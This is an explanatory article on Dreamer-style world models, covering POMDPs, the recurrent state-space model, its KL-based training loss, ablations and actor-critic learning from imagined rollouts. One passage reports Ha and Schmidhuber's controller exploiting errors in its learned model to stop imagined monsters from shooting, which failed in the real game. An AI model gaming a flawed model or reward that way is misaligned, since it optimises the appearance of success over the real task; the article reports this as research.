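# Dreamer-style world models: planning from pixels and the limits of a flat latent state space

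## The problem of planning from pixels

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In this setting, a world model is a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get if it takes given actions. Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model from images and then learn how to act from futures that the model generates. The term "world model" is now used much more broadly. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that works on three-dimensional scenes, sorts the systems called world models into renderers, which produce pixels for people to look at; simulators, which produce a description of a scene that programs can compute with; and planners, which produce actions. Dreamer comes from the older tradition that gave the term its technical meaning,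 in which an agent acts, the world changes, and the agent gets a partial view of the result.

A robot might have to drive onto the only white floor tile in a building of nine rooms, arranged in a three-by-three grid. The tile is several rooms away. Each room is four tiles by four, and many of the rooms look much the same. The robot has a camera but no map, and at every step it can turn left, turn right or move one tile forward. *Learning Spatial and Temporal Hierarchies* (de Tinguy, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2023) tested navigation agents in similar simulated mazes of nine to twenty rooms.

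### Reward, policy and value

The standard formalism is the Markov decision process. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains it for newcomers. At each step the agent is in a state s and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and returns a numerical reward r. For the robot, the reward could be 1 for driving onto the white tile and 0 for everything else. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to learn the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by γᵗ if it arrives t steps from now. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, strongly affects how much distant goals count. With γ at 0.99, a white tile 40 steps away contributes 0.67 to the return. With γ at 0.9 it contributes about 0.015, which a learning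 algorithm can easily fail to distinguish from noise.

A value function gives the expected return from each state. It depends on the policy, as Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's usual textbook, point out. The tile next to the white one has a high value for a robot that drives forward, and a value of zero for a robot that spins on the spot for ever. The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads:

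V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

Because of this equation, an agent doesn't need to look 40 steps ahead to reach something 40 steps away. If the state values are accurate, it can compare the states one step away and move to the best one, because their values already include the rewards that come later. A short look ahead won't make up for inaccurate values.

### What the camera leaves out

The equation assumes that the state is Markov, meaning that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. The robot's position and heading, the layout of the building and the location of the white tile together form a Markov state. The camera image does not, because walls hide the other rooms and one grey corner looks like another (perceptual aliasing). The robot may therefore need to turn in opposite directions at two places where the camera image is identical. This problem is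 called partial observability, meaning that the current observation does not reveal everything that matters for the future.

The formal version is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It keeps the states, actions and rewards and adds an observation model, P(o | s′, a), which is the probability of observing o after taking action a and arriving in s′. Since the agent has no access to the state, it works instead with a belief state, a probability distribution over the situations it might be in, given all it has seen and done. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes the update, which is Bayes' rule:

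b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief b, and the factor in front reweights each state by how well it accounts for the new image. Suppose for simplicity that the robot does have a floor plan of nine rooms, three purple and four green, and only has to work out which room it is in. At the start, each room has probability 1/9. The camera shows purple walls, so the probability of each purple room rises to 1/3 and the rest fall to zero. Each purple room has one door. Two of these doors lead to different green rooms, and the third leads to a room that isn't green. The robot drives through the door and the camera shows green. The belief is now one half on each of two green rooms, whereas the image alone would leave all four green rooms possible.

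In principle, the belief state is all an agent needs. Kevin Murphy's survey, also called *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes it as a sufficient statistic for the best policy, but calls computing the belief and the corresponding policy "wildly intractable". In the nine rooms, for example, the robot can stand on any of 144 tiles and face any of four directions, which makes 576 possibilities. If the white tile could also be anywhere, there are 82,944. If each of the twelve walls between neighbouring rooms may or may not have a door, there are about 340 million, and an exact belief state needs a probability for each one.

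### Why a compact state helps

If a planner skipped hidden states and treated each image as a state, it would meet a new state at almost every step, because a robot's camera hardly ever produces exactly the same image twice. Even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the size to which Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) shrank their video frames in *World Models*, contains 12,288 numbers, most of which have no bearing on where to drive. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, texture, sensor noise, background clutter, and changes of viewpoint and lighting dominate raw video.

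The difference between two images is also a poor measure of how far apart they were taken. A quarter turn on the spot changes nearly every pixel but leaves the robot on the same tile, while the views from two corners at opposite ends of the building may differ in only a handful of pixels. A planner that works in images must also predict a sequence of whole images for every course of action it considers. With three possible actions at each of 40 steps, there are about 10¹⁹ courses of action.

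A latent state is a compact vector of numbers that summarises what a world model has seen so far. For one of their tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber used 32 numbers per frame, 1/384 as many as in the image itself. Once a model can predict the next vector from the current one and an action, it can run many steps ahead without generating any images. There are still 10¹⁹ possible courses of action, but trying each one takes much less computation.

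The vector can also carry memory. In the usual design, as Oh describes it, a recurrent network (one that feeds part of its own output back in at the next step) accumulates information over time and so retains things that the current image lacks. The latent state must then both summarise the image and stand in for the belief state. The second task is much harder because a few hundred numbers cannot hold 340 million separate probabilities. What the vector retains about rooms now out of sight therefore depends on what training rewarded it for retaining.

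### Learning with and without a model

*The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the usual distinction between model-free and model-based learning. A model-free agent learns a policy directly from experience, often with the help of a value function. A model-based agent also learns how the world responds to actions. It can then practise on experience generated by the model or, in online planning, search through possible action sequences when it needs to act. The model-free robot has to stumble on the white tile many times before its policy improves much, and if someone moves the tile, it has to start more or less afresh. A model of the doors and walls would still be accurate after the move, but any errors in the model carry over into what the agent learns or plans.

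The idea that an internal model could predict events goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason with small-scale models of reality. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), Sutton described Dyna, a learning agent built on this idea. After each real step, the agent updated its policy, value function and one-step model of the world. It then took hypothetical steps inside the model and applied the same updates to the policy and value function.

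Sutton tested Dyna on a maze of six by nine cells, with a reward only at the goal. With no hypothetical steps, each early trip to the goal extended the policy by about one move back from the goal. With 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, the agent generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. In a second experiment, Sutton blocked a path that the agents had learned. The original version of Dyna then collected almost no further reward, and two variants needed about 800 steps to find a way around.

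The agent in Sutton's maze always had its exact location, so no two open cells looked the same to it. Sutton listed this as a limit of his results, along with state spaces small enough to store in tables. The robot in the building has neither advantage. Some researchers were already worried about scale. In 1992, Satinder Singh's *Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Abstract Models* proposed H-DYNA, which added models that leave out temporal detail.

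*Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (Schmidhuber, 1990) addressed hidden information with two recurrent networks, a model and a controller. The model learned to predict the agent's next inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" inputs that served as reward. The controller chose actions and learned by tracing predicted pain back through the model to the actions that had led to it. The test was to balance a pole on a cart without any reading of how fast either was moving, so a single observation was never enough. The pole stayed up for about 25 time steps before learning and, in some trials, for more than 1,000 after a few hundred attempts. Those best runs replaced the learned model with the true equations of motion, so they are better evidence for the controller than for the model. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) came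 closer to online planning by chaining copies of a learned model together and adjusting a proposed plan by gradient descent through the chain.

Schmidhuber acknowledged that the method was impractical when a long time passes between an action and its consequences, and pointed to early work on networks that generate subgoals. No one got the general scheme to work well on images until 28 years later.

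Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 agent had three parts. V was an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image into a short code z and rebuild the image from it. M was a recurrent network with a memory h, which took the current code and action and output a probability distribution over the next code. C, the controller, was a single linear layer that turned z and h into an action. For a simulated car race, they trained V and M on 10,000 episodes of random driving, with no information about reward. They then trained C in the simulator itself, using an evolutionary search over its 867 parameters.

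A controller that received only z wobbled, missed sharp corners and scored 632 on average. When it also received h, it scored 906, just over the 900 needed to solve the task. A larger controller with 1,443 parameters but no h scored 788, so adding the memory h improved the score more than enlarging the controller did.

The second experiment used a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs. This time C trained entirely inside M. It then survived for an average of 1,092 time steps in the real game, where 750 counts as solving the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the paper with the first success at this kind of learning from pixels at scale, and Fortune (2026) traces many of today's world-model projects back to it.

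Early versions of C found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from ever shooting. With almost all randomness removed from M's predictions, C survived for 2,086 steps in the imagined game but only 193 in the real one, slightly fewer than a random policy. Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the imagined game more random than the real one, which left C fewer reliable errors to exploit.

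Other weaknesses would matter more to the robot. V reproduced the brick pattern on the walls in Doom but lost the road tiles in the car race, which the reward depended on. A white tile across a room covers only a few pixels and could be lost the same way. Random driving was enough to learn a race track, but a robot that turns and rolls at random will rarely get far from the room it started in. Ha and Schmidhuber expected that harder worlds would need repeated rounds of exploring and retraining. They also conceded that their agent simulated the future one time step at a time, without the hierarchical planning that people use.

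De Tinguy and colleagues generalize that last point, using Dreamer as one example. They argue that world models with a single level of latent state plan poorly over long stretches, and do worst where different places look alike.

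## How Dreamer turns images into a latent state

Whether that criticism is fair depends on what Dreamer's latent state contains and how training shapes it. Danijar Hafner and co-authors developed the design over four agents: PlaNet (2018), Dreamer (2019), DreamerV2 (2020) and DreamerV3 (2023, published in *Nature* in 2025). PlaNet chooses actions by planning online, while the Dreamer agents learn a policy. All four use the same kind of dynamics model, the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced with PlaNet.

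### One step of the model

The latent state has two parts. A recurrent network computes the vector h without any randomness, and the model draws z at random from a probability distribution. At each time step t, with action a and camera image o, three things happen (the sign ~ means "drawn from"):

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)

Suppose the robot has just driven through a doorway. The recurrent network f combines the old h, the old z and the action "forward" into a new h. Before the model uses the new camera image, a small network p takes this h alone and produces a distribution over z, the predicted state (the prior). It might give equal probability to a green room and a purple one. The encoder q then combines h with the image and produces another distribution, the corrected state (the posterior), which strongly favours green. The model draws z from the corrected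 distribution and feeds it into f at the next step.

This follows the pattern of the belief update, first predicting from the action and then correcting with the observation. Hafner and colleagues compare it to a Kalman filter, a classic method for tracking a moving object by alternating the same two steps. The RSSM's encoder, however, is a neural network that learns to produce a usable approximation of the update, and no part of the model applies Bayes' rule itself.

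The model has no images during imagination, so it feeds the predicted ẑ into the next step instead of the corrected z. It can repeat this for any number of steps, given a source of actions.

Three more networks, usually called heads, take h and z as input. The decoder reconstructs the camera image, the reward head predicts the reward, and the continuation head predicts whether the episode continues or has just ended. The decoder only provides a training signal, since neither PlaNet nor Dreamer generates images when choosing actions.

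The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns memory to h and uncertainty to z. That is broadly right, but z is also the only route by which an image enters the latent state, because h receives the previous z and never the image itself. This was a deliberate choice in PlaNet. If images could flow straight into h, the decoder could copy them from there, and z would not need to carry any information.

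### Why PlaNet joined a deterministic and a sampled path

A simpler model could use only the sampled part of the state, but then every fact would have to survive a new random draw at every step. If a fact has a 99% chance of surviving each draw, it has about a 60% chance of surviving 50. In theory the model could learn to switch off the randomness for the numbers that serve as memory, but Hafner and colleagues point out that training may not find this solution. The deterministic part, h, carries information from step to step without this noise.

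With a purely deterministic state, the model has to make a single prediction even if a door sometimes leads to a green room and sometimes to a purple one. The model's errors are also fixed, which makes them easy for a planner to exploit, as happened in Ha and Schmidhuber's imagined Doom game.

The PlaNet paper tested both simpler models on six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged walker walk and swinging up a pole on a cart. Each version had five training runs. The full RSSM did best on all six tasks. The sampled part mattered more, because the agent did not learn at all without it. The paper suggests that the tasks may look random to an agent that can't observe the full starting state, or that the noise may push the planner towards action sequences that leave some margin for error.

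These tasks require little memory. In one, the cart can roll out of the camera's view, so the agent has to remember its position for a while, but none requires anything like a map of nine rooms. The ablation is good evidence that control from images needs both parts, but because the tasks require so little memory, it is weak evidence about how much h can hold.

In a separate test of what the latent state contains, Hafner and colleagues froze a trained PlaNet model and trained small networks to read the simulator's true positions, velocities and rewards from that state. The state contained most of this information, and the model could predict it further ahead than the 12 steps over which PlaNet plans.

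### The training loss, term by term

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, give the loss for DreamerV3. Training adds up the following quantity over every step of a recorded sequence and adjusts all parts of the world model together to make it small:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

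L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ)) ])

The prediction loss, L_pred, is small when the three heads give high probability to the image o, the reward r and the continuation flag c that actually occurred. For images, the loss reduces to the squared error over all the pixels.

The other two terms compare the corrected state with the predicted one. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution stands in for another. For distributions q and p over a set of classes, it is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over the classes. Take a variable with only two classes, green and purple. If the corrected distribution is (0.9, 0.1) and the predicted one is (0.5, 0.5), then

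KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats

A nat is a unit of information, equal to about 1.44 bits. The KL would be zero if the prediction had also been (0.9, 0.1). A real latent state has many such variables, and their KLs are summed.

L_dyn and L_rep always have the same value, but they differ in where they place sg, the stop-gradient, which makes training treat whatever is inside it as a constant. In L_dyn the corrected state is constant, so training moves only the prediction towards it, and the model learns to predict. In L_rep the prediction is constant and training moves the corrected state towards it, so the encoder learns to leave out details that the model can't predict. L_rep has a tenth of the weight of L_dyn, so training mostly adjusts the prediction.

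The encoder could trivially minimize both KL terms by producing the same distribution for every image, which would make z perfectly predictable but useless. The floor of 1 nat, also known as "free nats" or "free bits", guards against this. When the KL at some step falls below 1, the max function returns 1, so both terms have zero gradient and only the prediction loss trains the model. If the two-class variable above were the entire state, its KL of 0.37 nats would be below the floor and neither term would have any effect.

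The KL terms also train h to retain information from earlier images. They penalize any information that z takes from the current image and that h did not predict. The model therefore incurs the smallest penalty for reconstructing a room the robot has visited before if h already carries the room's features. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) derive the objective from this idea in *Dream to Control* and argue that it encourages the model to learn long-term dependencies.

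The floor weakens this pressure for small facts. Suppose the model predicts everything about the next room except whether the walls are green or purple, even though the robot was in that room ten steps ago. Seeing the colour in the image adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the KL. That is below the floor, so the KL terms don't train h to retain the colour next time. The image loss doesn't either, since z supplies the colour as soon as the robot is in the room. A new view will often contain enough unpredicted details to bring the total above the floor, but the model can fail to learn a single bit that distinguishes two otherwise identical rooms.

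The length of the training sequences sets another limit. PlaNet, Dreamer and DreamerV2 train on batches of 50 sequences, each 50 steps long, and DreamerV3 on batches of 16 sequences, each 64 steps long. These sequences are usually cut from much longer episodes. PlaNet's equations assume a fixed initial state, so when a sequence starts in the middle of an episode, h contains no information from before the cut. DreamerV3 stores the latent states along with the images as it collects experience, and starts each training sequence from the stored state. Because the network keeps changing, DreamerV3 also updates the stored states with newly computed ones.

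Stored states let h carry information across a cut, but gradients still stop there. If the robot passes the white tile at step 10 and needs its location at step 200, no single training sequence contains both moments, so training can't directly teach the model to retain the location. The model can retain it only if the ways of remembering it learned within 64-step sequences also work over longer stretches.

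### From Gaussian to categorical states

In PlaNet and the first Dreamer, z consists of 30 numbers, each drawn from its own Gaussian (a bell curve). *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) replaced them with 32 categorical variables, each with 32 possible classes. This makes z a list of 1,024 zeros and ones, with exactly 32 ones. Sampling a class is a discrete step, so gradients can't pass through it. DreamerV2 therefore uses a "straight-through" gradient, which keeps the sampled class in the forward computation but computes gradients as if the class probabilities had been used instead.

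On 55 Atari games, the categorical version beat the Gaussian one on 42, lost on 8 and tied on 5. Its average score, as a fraction of the human world record and capped at 1 for each game, was 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the Gaussian version. The ablations used a slightly earlier version of the agent and only two training runs per game, but a margin of 42 to 8 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Hafner and colleagues write that they do not know why categorical variables help, but they list several hypotheses. One is that categorical variables better represent futures with several distinct outcomes. If the next room is either green or purple, a single Gaussian has to spread over both and everything in between because it has only one peak, while a categorical variable can put half its probability on each. They also suggest that sparse codes generalise better, that straight-through gradients are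 less prone to exploding or vanishing, and that classes suit abrupt events such as entering a new room.

Categorical variables only partly solve the problem of split futures, because the model draws each variable independently given h. Suppose one variable encodes the wall colour and another encodes whether there is a door on the left, and that green rooms always have this door and other rooms never do. If h makes green and non-green rooms equally likely, half of the model's draws will be green rooms without the door or non-green rooms with it. A single variable could encode both facts, and L_rep pushes the encoder towards states for which independent draws work well, but the model's structure does not enforce consistency.

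DreamerV2 also changed the KL term used to train the state. PlaNet and Dreamer had used a single KL term with a floor of 3 nats. Early in training the predictions are poor, and an evenly balanced KL pulls the encoder towards them. DreamerV2 dropped the floor and split the KL into two parts, with 80% of the weight on improving the prediction and 20% on moving the corrected state towards it. This KL balancing helped on 44 games and hurt on 6. Removing it lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.16, a bigger drop than going back to Gaussians caused.

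DreamerV2 needed different KL weights for Atari (0.1) and continuous control (1.0). A high weight simplifies the representation, which helps in cluttered three-dimensional scenes but would remove details the agent needs in games where single pixels matter. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3 could use one setting for all tasks if it combined a small weight on L_rep with a floor, now set at 1 nat.

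Most of the other changes in DreamerV3 deal with numbers of very different sizes:

- **A little uniform noise.** Each categorical distribution is 99% network output and 1% uniform. No probability can then reach zero, which prevents sudden spikes in the KL. In the two-class example, the worst possible KL drops from infinity to about 5.2 nats.
- **Symlog.** The function symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1) compresses large values and barely alters small ones, so 1,000 becomes about 6.9 and 0.1 becomes about 0.095. DreamerV3 applies it to inputs that are lists of measurements rather than images.
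- **Rewards as classes.** The reward head spreads probability over a fixed set of values, spaced ever further apart, and its prediction is the weighted average. A reward of 1,000 then produces gradients no larger than a reward of 1.

In an ablation on 14 tasks, each of these techniques improved performance on average, and the KL objective helped most. Each could be essential on some tasks and make no difference on others.

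| Agent | Sampled part z | Units in h | KL terms | Training batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | 30 Gaussians | 200 | one term, floor of 3 nats | 50 sequences of 50 steps |
| Dreamer | 30 Gaussians | 200 | one term, floor of 3 nats | 50 sequences of 50 steps |
| DreamerV2 | 32 variables of 32 classes | 600 | split 80/20, no floor | 50 sequences of 50 steps |
| DreamerV3 (default size) | categorical, 64 classes per variable | 8,192 | weights 1 and 0.1, floor of 1 nat | 16 sequences of 64 steps |

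The memory h has grown about fortyfold since PlaNet, while the training sequences have grown by 14 steps. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* lists versions that replace the recurrent network with transformers or structured state-space (S4) models.

### What "Markov" means for this state

Dreamer's policy receives only h and z. The 2019 paper justifies this by calling the latent states Markovian, and the DreamerV2 paper contrasts them with the real environment, which is not Markovian. "Markovian" can refer to two different properties here, and only one is certain to hold.

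In Dreamer's imagined rollouts, the next latent state depends only on the current one and the action, so the imagined world is Markov by construction, even if the model is bad. This does not guarantee that h and z contain everything from the robot's past that bears on the real future. If h has lost the location of the white tile, the model will generate rollouts in which the tile could be anywhere. These rollouts are still Markov, and the policy will learn to act in them as though no information were missing.

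In *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) describes recurrent latent models as approximations of an exact belief state, and notes that a state can be good enough to predict observations but still lack distinctions that matter for reward. The Markov property is therefore an assumption about what information h retains, and no term in the loss guarantees that it holds.

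*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) shows DreamerV3 failing in a randomly generated maze. After the agent returns to its starting position, the model predicts a future that doesn't match what the agent observed there before. Burchi et al. chose this example to illustrate the failure, so we can't infer from it how common the failure is.

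In *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024) took trained DreamerV3 agents and, at each decision, adjusted h by gradient steps to make the futures imagined from it less uncertain, while keeping the network weights fixed. Both image reconstructions and scores improved in three-dimensional navigation tasks, which suggests that h was not already the best summary available to the model. The score gains are harder to interpret, because the gradient also ran through the policy and may simply have led to better actions. Agents with less training gained most, so part of the shortfall probably comes from too little training rather than from the design of the state.

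### Learning the state without reconstructing images

The decoder strongly influences what the state contains. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the pixel loss forces all information about the observations through the model's hidden state, whether or not it matters for the task. DreamerV2 did badly at Video Pinball, which Hafner and colleagues suspect is because the ball occupies a single pixel. That is one pixel in 4,096 in a 64 by 64 image, so leaving out the ball barely increases the loss. Leaving out a distant white tile would also add very little.

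One alternative is to train the state on reward alone. In principle this is enough, given plenty of varied data, and the state would keep the tile and discard the wallpaper. But a robot that gets no reward until it reaches the tile has no training signal until then. Another option is a contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each latent state with its own image among all the images in the batch. The state must then carry enough information to tell the images apart, but it doesn't need enough to redraw them.

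Hafner and colleagues compared all three training signals in the first Dreamer. Reconstruction did best on most of the control tasks, the contrastive loss solved about half of them, and reward prediction alone was not enough. In DreamerV2, stopping the image loss from shaping the latent state lowered scores on 51 of 55 games and reduced the average from 0.25 to 0.01. Stopping the reward loss instead left the average at 0.24. In a similar ablation, DreamerV3 also depended mainly on reconstruction. Both ablations removed the image signal without replacing it, so they show that Dreamer needs a rich training signal, but not that the signal has to be pixels.

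A third alternative is latent prediction, used in joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), in which the model predicts a vector computed from the image instead of the image itself. The encoder can collapse by mapping every image to the same vector, since the prediction is then always right. Earlier versions of Dreamer without a decoder guarded against this with methods such as predicting actions or training on randomly altered copies of each image.

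Three papers from March 2026 narrow the gap. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) prevents collapse by penalising redundancy, which forces different components of the representation to carry different information. It is competitive with DreamerV3 on two sets of control and manipulation tasks and trains 1.59 times as fast. It does much better on a set of tasks where the relevant objects are tiny, which supports the explanation for Video Pinball. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) predicts continuous, deterministic representations and matches Dreamer on Crafter, a survival game on which earlier decoder-free agents had fallen behind.

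*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) is the most relevant to the robot's problem. Its agent, NE-Dreamer, uses a transformer to predict the encoder's output for the next image. NE-Dreamer matches strong agents on standard control tasks and beats them on DeepMind Lab navigation tasks that require long-term memory. In the ablations, the improvement depended on the transformer and on using the next step as the target. The navigation advantage therefore comes at least partly from a different kind of memory, so removing the decoder from an ordinary RSSM might not reproduce it.

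## How Dreamer learns behaviour from imagined futures

A world model does not choose actions by itself, so Dreamer adds two small networks, a policy and a value function, which the Dreamer papers call the actor and the critic. In DreamerV2, each has about one million parameters, compared with 20 million for the world model.

### The loop

Hafner and colleagues start the 2019 agent with five episodes of random actions. After that, the agent alternates between 100 training steps and one new episode in the environment. A training step goes as follows:

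1. Draw a batch of recorded sequences, compute the corrected states and update the world model.
2. Use each of the 2,500 corrected states in the batch as a starting point.
3. From each starting point, run the model forward for 15 steps. At every step the policy picks an action and the model predicts the next latent state.
4. Predict the reward and the value of every imagined state.
5. Combine rewards and values into an estimate of the return from each state.
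6. Adjust the policy to make these estimates larger, and the value function to match them.

Then the agent acts for one episode. It encodes each camera image, uses the policy to choose an action, takes that action with random noise added to keep exploring, and stores the results for later training.

Imagination starts from corrected states, so each starting h already contains whatever the model has retained from real images, and prediction errors have only 15 steps to grow. If the recorded robot turned right at a junction, an imagined one can still turn left from the same spot. The current policy chooses every imagined action, while the recorded actions come from older versions of it. Imagined states also take little compute to generate. In its Atari runs, DreamerV2 learned from 468 billion imagined states and 50 million real inputs, a ratio of nearly 10,000 to one.

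The world model stays fixed during steps 3 to 6. Otherwise training could increase the estimated return by making the model predict rewards that don't exist.

### The λ-return

There are several ways to estimate the return from an imagined state. The simplest is to take the predicted reward for one step and add the discounted value of the next state. This relies almost entirely on the value function, which is poor early in training. Another is to add up the predicted rewards all the way to the end of the rollout and only then add a value. This relies more on the model, and on which actions the policy happened to draw. The λ-return is a weighted average of these two and everything in between. In the form that Hafner and colleagues give for DreamerV3, it is

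Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ [ (1 − λ) v(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁ ]

where r is the predicted reward, c the predicted continuation flag, v the value function and s the latent state (h and z together). At the last imagined state, R is simply v. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step estimate and setting it to 1 gives the full-length one. All three Dreamer agents use 0.95.

Suppose the robot imagines driving through a doorway in three steps, and that scraping the door frame costs 0.1. The white tile, worth 1, is somewhere beyond the door, so the rollout ends before the robot gets there. The predicted rewards are 0, −0.1 and 0, and the values of the four states s₀ to s₃ are 0.35, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.80. With γ = 0.997 and c = 1 throughout, the calculation runs backwards from the end:

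R₃ = 0.80

R₂ = 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 0.80

R₁ = −0.1 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 0.68

R₀ = 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.68) ≈ 0.66

The new estimate for s₀ is 0.66, up from 0.35, although the only nonzero reward in the rollout was a penalty. The increase comes from the value at s₃. If the agent added up only the predicted rewards, the return would be about −0.1, and the policy would learn to avoid the door.

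In a rollout of 15 steps, the estimate that uses all 15 has a weight of 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49, and the shorter ones share the rest. Dreamer always uses the last value estimate at the same depth, however unfamiliar the imagined states have become by then. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this depth adaptive. Its algorithm scores the states along each rollout with a learned measure of density, roughly how typical they are of recorded experience, and uses the scores to decide where the value estimate should replace the rest of the rollout. The cut-off can be sharp or gradual, but the algorithm always keeps a minimum number of steps.

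### Training the value function

The value function learns by moving its output towards the λ-return, so in the example v(s₀) moves from 0.35 towards 0.66. Dreamer and DreamerV2 minimize the squared difference between the two. DreamerV3 instead predicts a probability distribution over possible returns, as its reward head does for rewards. The distribution of returns often has more than one peak. A robot that can't tell which of two doors leads to the tile may get a return of 0.9 or 0.3, but rarely anything in between.

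These targets contain the value function's own output, so its errors can feed back into its training. DreamerV2 limits this by computing the targets with a copy of the value network that is updated only every 100 gradient steps. DreamerV3 computes them with the current network, but penalizes it when its predictions differ from those of a copy whose weights are a slow-moving average of its own. DreamerV3 also initializes the final layers of the reward head and value function to zero, because random initial weights can predict large rewards that don't exist and delay learning.

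DreamerV3 trains its value function on recorded sequences as well as imagined ones. Hafner and colleagues added the loss on recorded sequences, with a weight of 0.3, for environments where rewards are hard to predict. It combines the rewards the agent received with the imagined returns from the same states. If the reward head misses the white tile because it is only a few pixels wide, the recorded reward of 1 can still reach the value function. The policy learns only from imagined trajectories, as Morihira and colleagues note, and they keep this design unchanged in R2-Dreamer.

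### Two ways to improve the policy

The 2019 Dreamer makes direct use of the fact that its world model is a neural network. The estimated return depends on the predicted rewards and values, these depend on the imagined states, the states depend on the actions, and the actions depend on the policy's weights. Every link in this chain is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in each weight would change the return. Actions are random, which would normally break the chain. Dreamer gets around this by drawing the noise separately and computing the action as

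a = tanh(μ + σε)

where the policy network outputs μ and σ, and ε is the noise. Gradients can then flow through μ and σ. Schmidhuber's controller of 1990 learned in much the same way, by tracing predicted pain back through a model. The advantage is that each rollout contains information about actions nobody tried. If a slightly sharper turn at step 2 would have lined the robot up better with the door at step 5, the gradient points towards the sharper turn.

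This works less well when actions are discrete, as in Atari games, and when the latent state is made of categorical variables. The gradients then have to pass through the straight-through approximation at every step, which biases them. DreamerV2 therefore adds an older method, Reinforce, which needs no gradient through the model. It compares the return from a rollout with the value function's estimate and makes the chosen action more likely if the return was higher, or less likely if it was lower. In the three-step example the difference is 0.66 − 0.35 = 0.31, so driving forward at s₀ becomes more likely. The difference may be due more to luck later in the rollout than to that first action, so single estimates are noisy and the method has to average over many rollouts, which the world model can generate in large numbers.

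Hafner and colleagues combine the two methods in one loss for DreamerV2:

L = −ρ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) sg(Rₜ − v(sₜ)) − (1 − ρ) Rₜ − η H[π(· | sₜ)]

The first term is Reinforce, the second is the gradient through the model, and ρ sets the balance between them. The third term rewards entropy H, which measures how spread out the action probabilities are, so that the policy doesn't settle on one action too early. Reinforce alone (ρ = 1) worked best for Atari, and gradients through the model alone (ρ = 0) worked best for continuous control. In an ablation on 55 Atari games, using only gradients through the model lowered the score on 44 games and raised it on 5. Using only Reinforce, compared with a mixture, lowered the score on 24 games and raised it on 18, which is close to no difference.

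DreamerV3 uses Reinforce for both discrete and continuous actions. So that the same entropy weight works for every task, it divides the difference R − v by the range of recent returns, measured from the 5th to the 95th percentile to limit the effect of outliers. It never divides by less than 1, because when rewards are rare, nearly all returns are close to zero, and dividing by their tiny range would amplify differences that are mostly noise.

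Reinforce gives an unbiased gradient estimate and backpropagation through the model gives a biased one, but that bias is measured only against returns in the imagined world. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through a wall, both methods will train the policy to try it. The outer loop corrects the error, because the next real episode records the collision and the world model then trains on it. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had no such correction because it learned its model only once, from random driving.

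### How fifteen steps can serve a longer task

Fifteen steps cover only one second of play in Atari games, where the agent repeats each action for four frames. Yet the robot can learn to reach a tile 40 steps away, because its value estimates spread backwards from the tile. Early on, the estimates become accurate only for states from which an imagined robot can reach the tile within 15 steps. After that, a rollout that starts 30 steps away ends in states whose values are already accurate, so its starting state gets an accurate value too. If each round of training were perfect, accurate values would spread back 15 steps per round, so 40 steps would take three rounds and 1,000 steps would take 67.

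In practice, each gradient step moves the value function only part of the way to its target, so each round takes many steps. Values also generalize to states that resemble the ones in training. This speeds up learning when similar states are about equally far from the tile and harms it when they aren't. The agent must have found the reward at least once, or the reward head has nothing to learn from. The agent's experience must also cover the route, at least in pieces, because every rollout starts from a recorded state.

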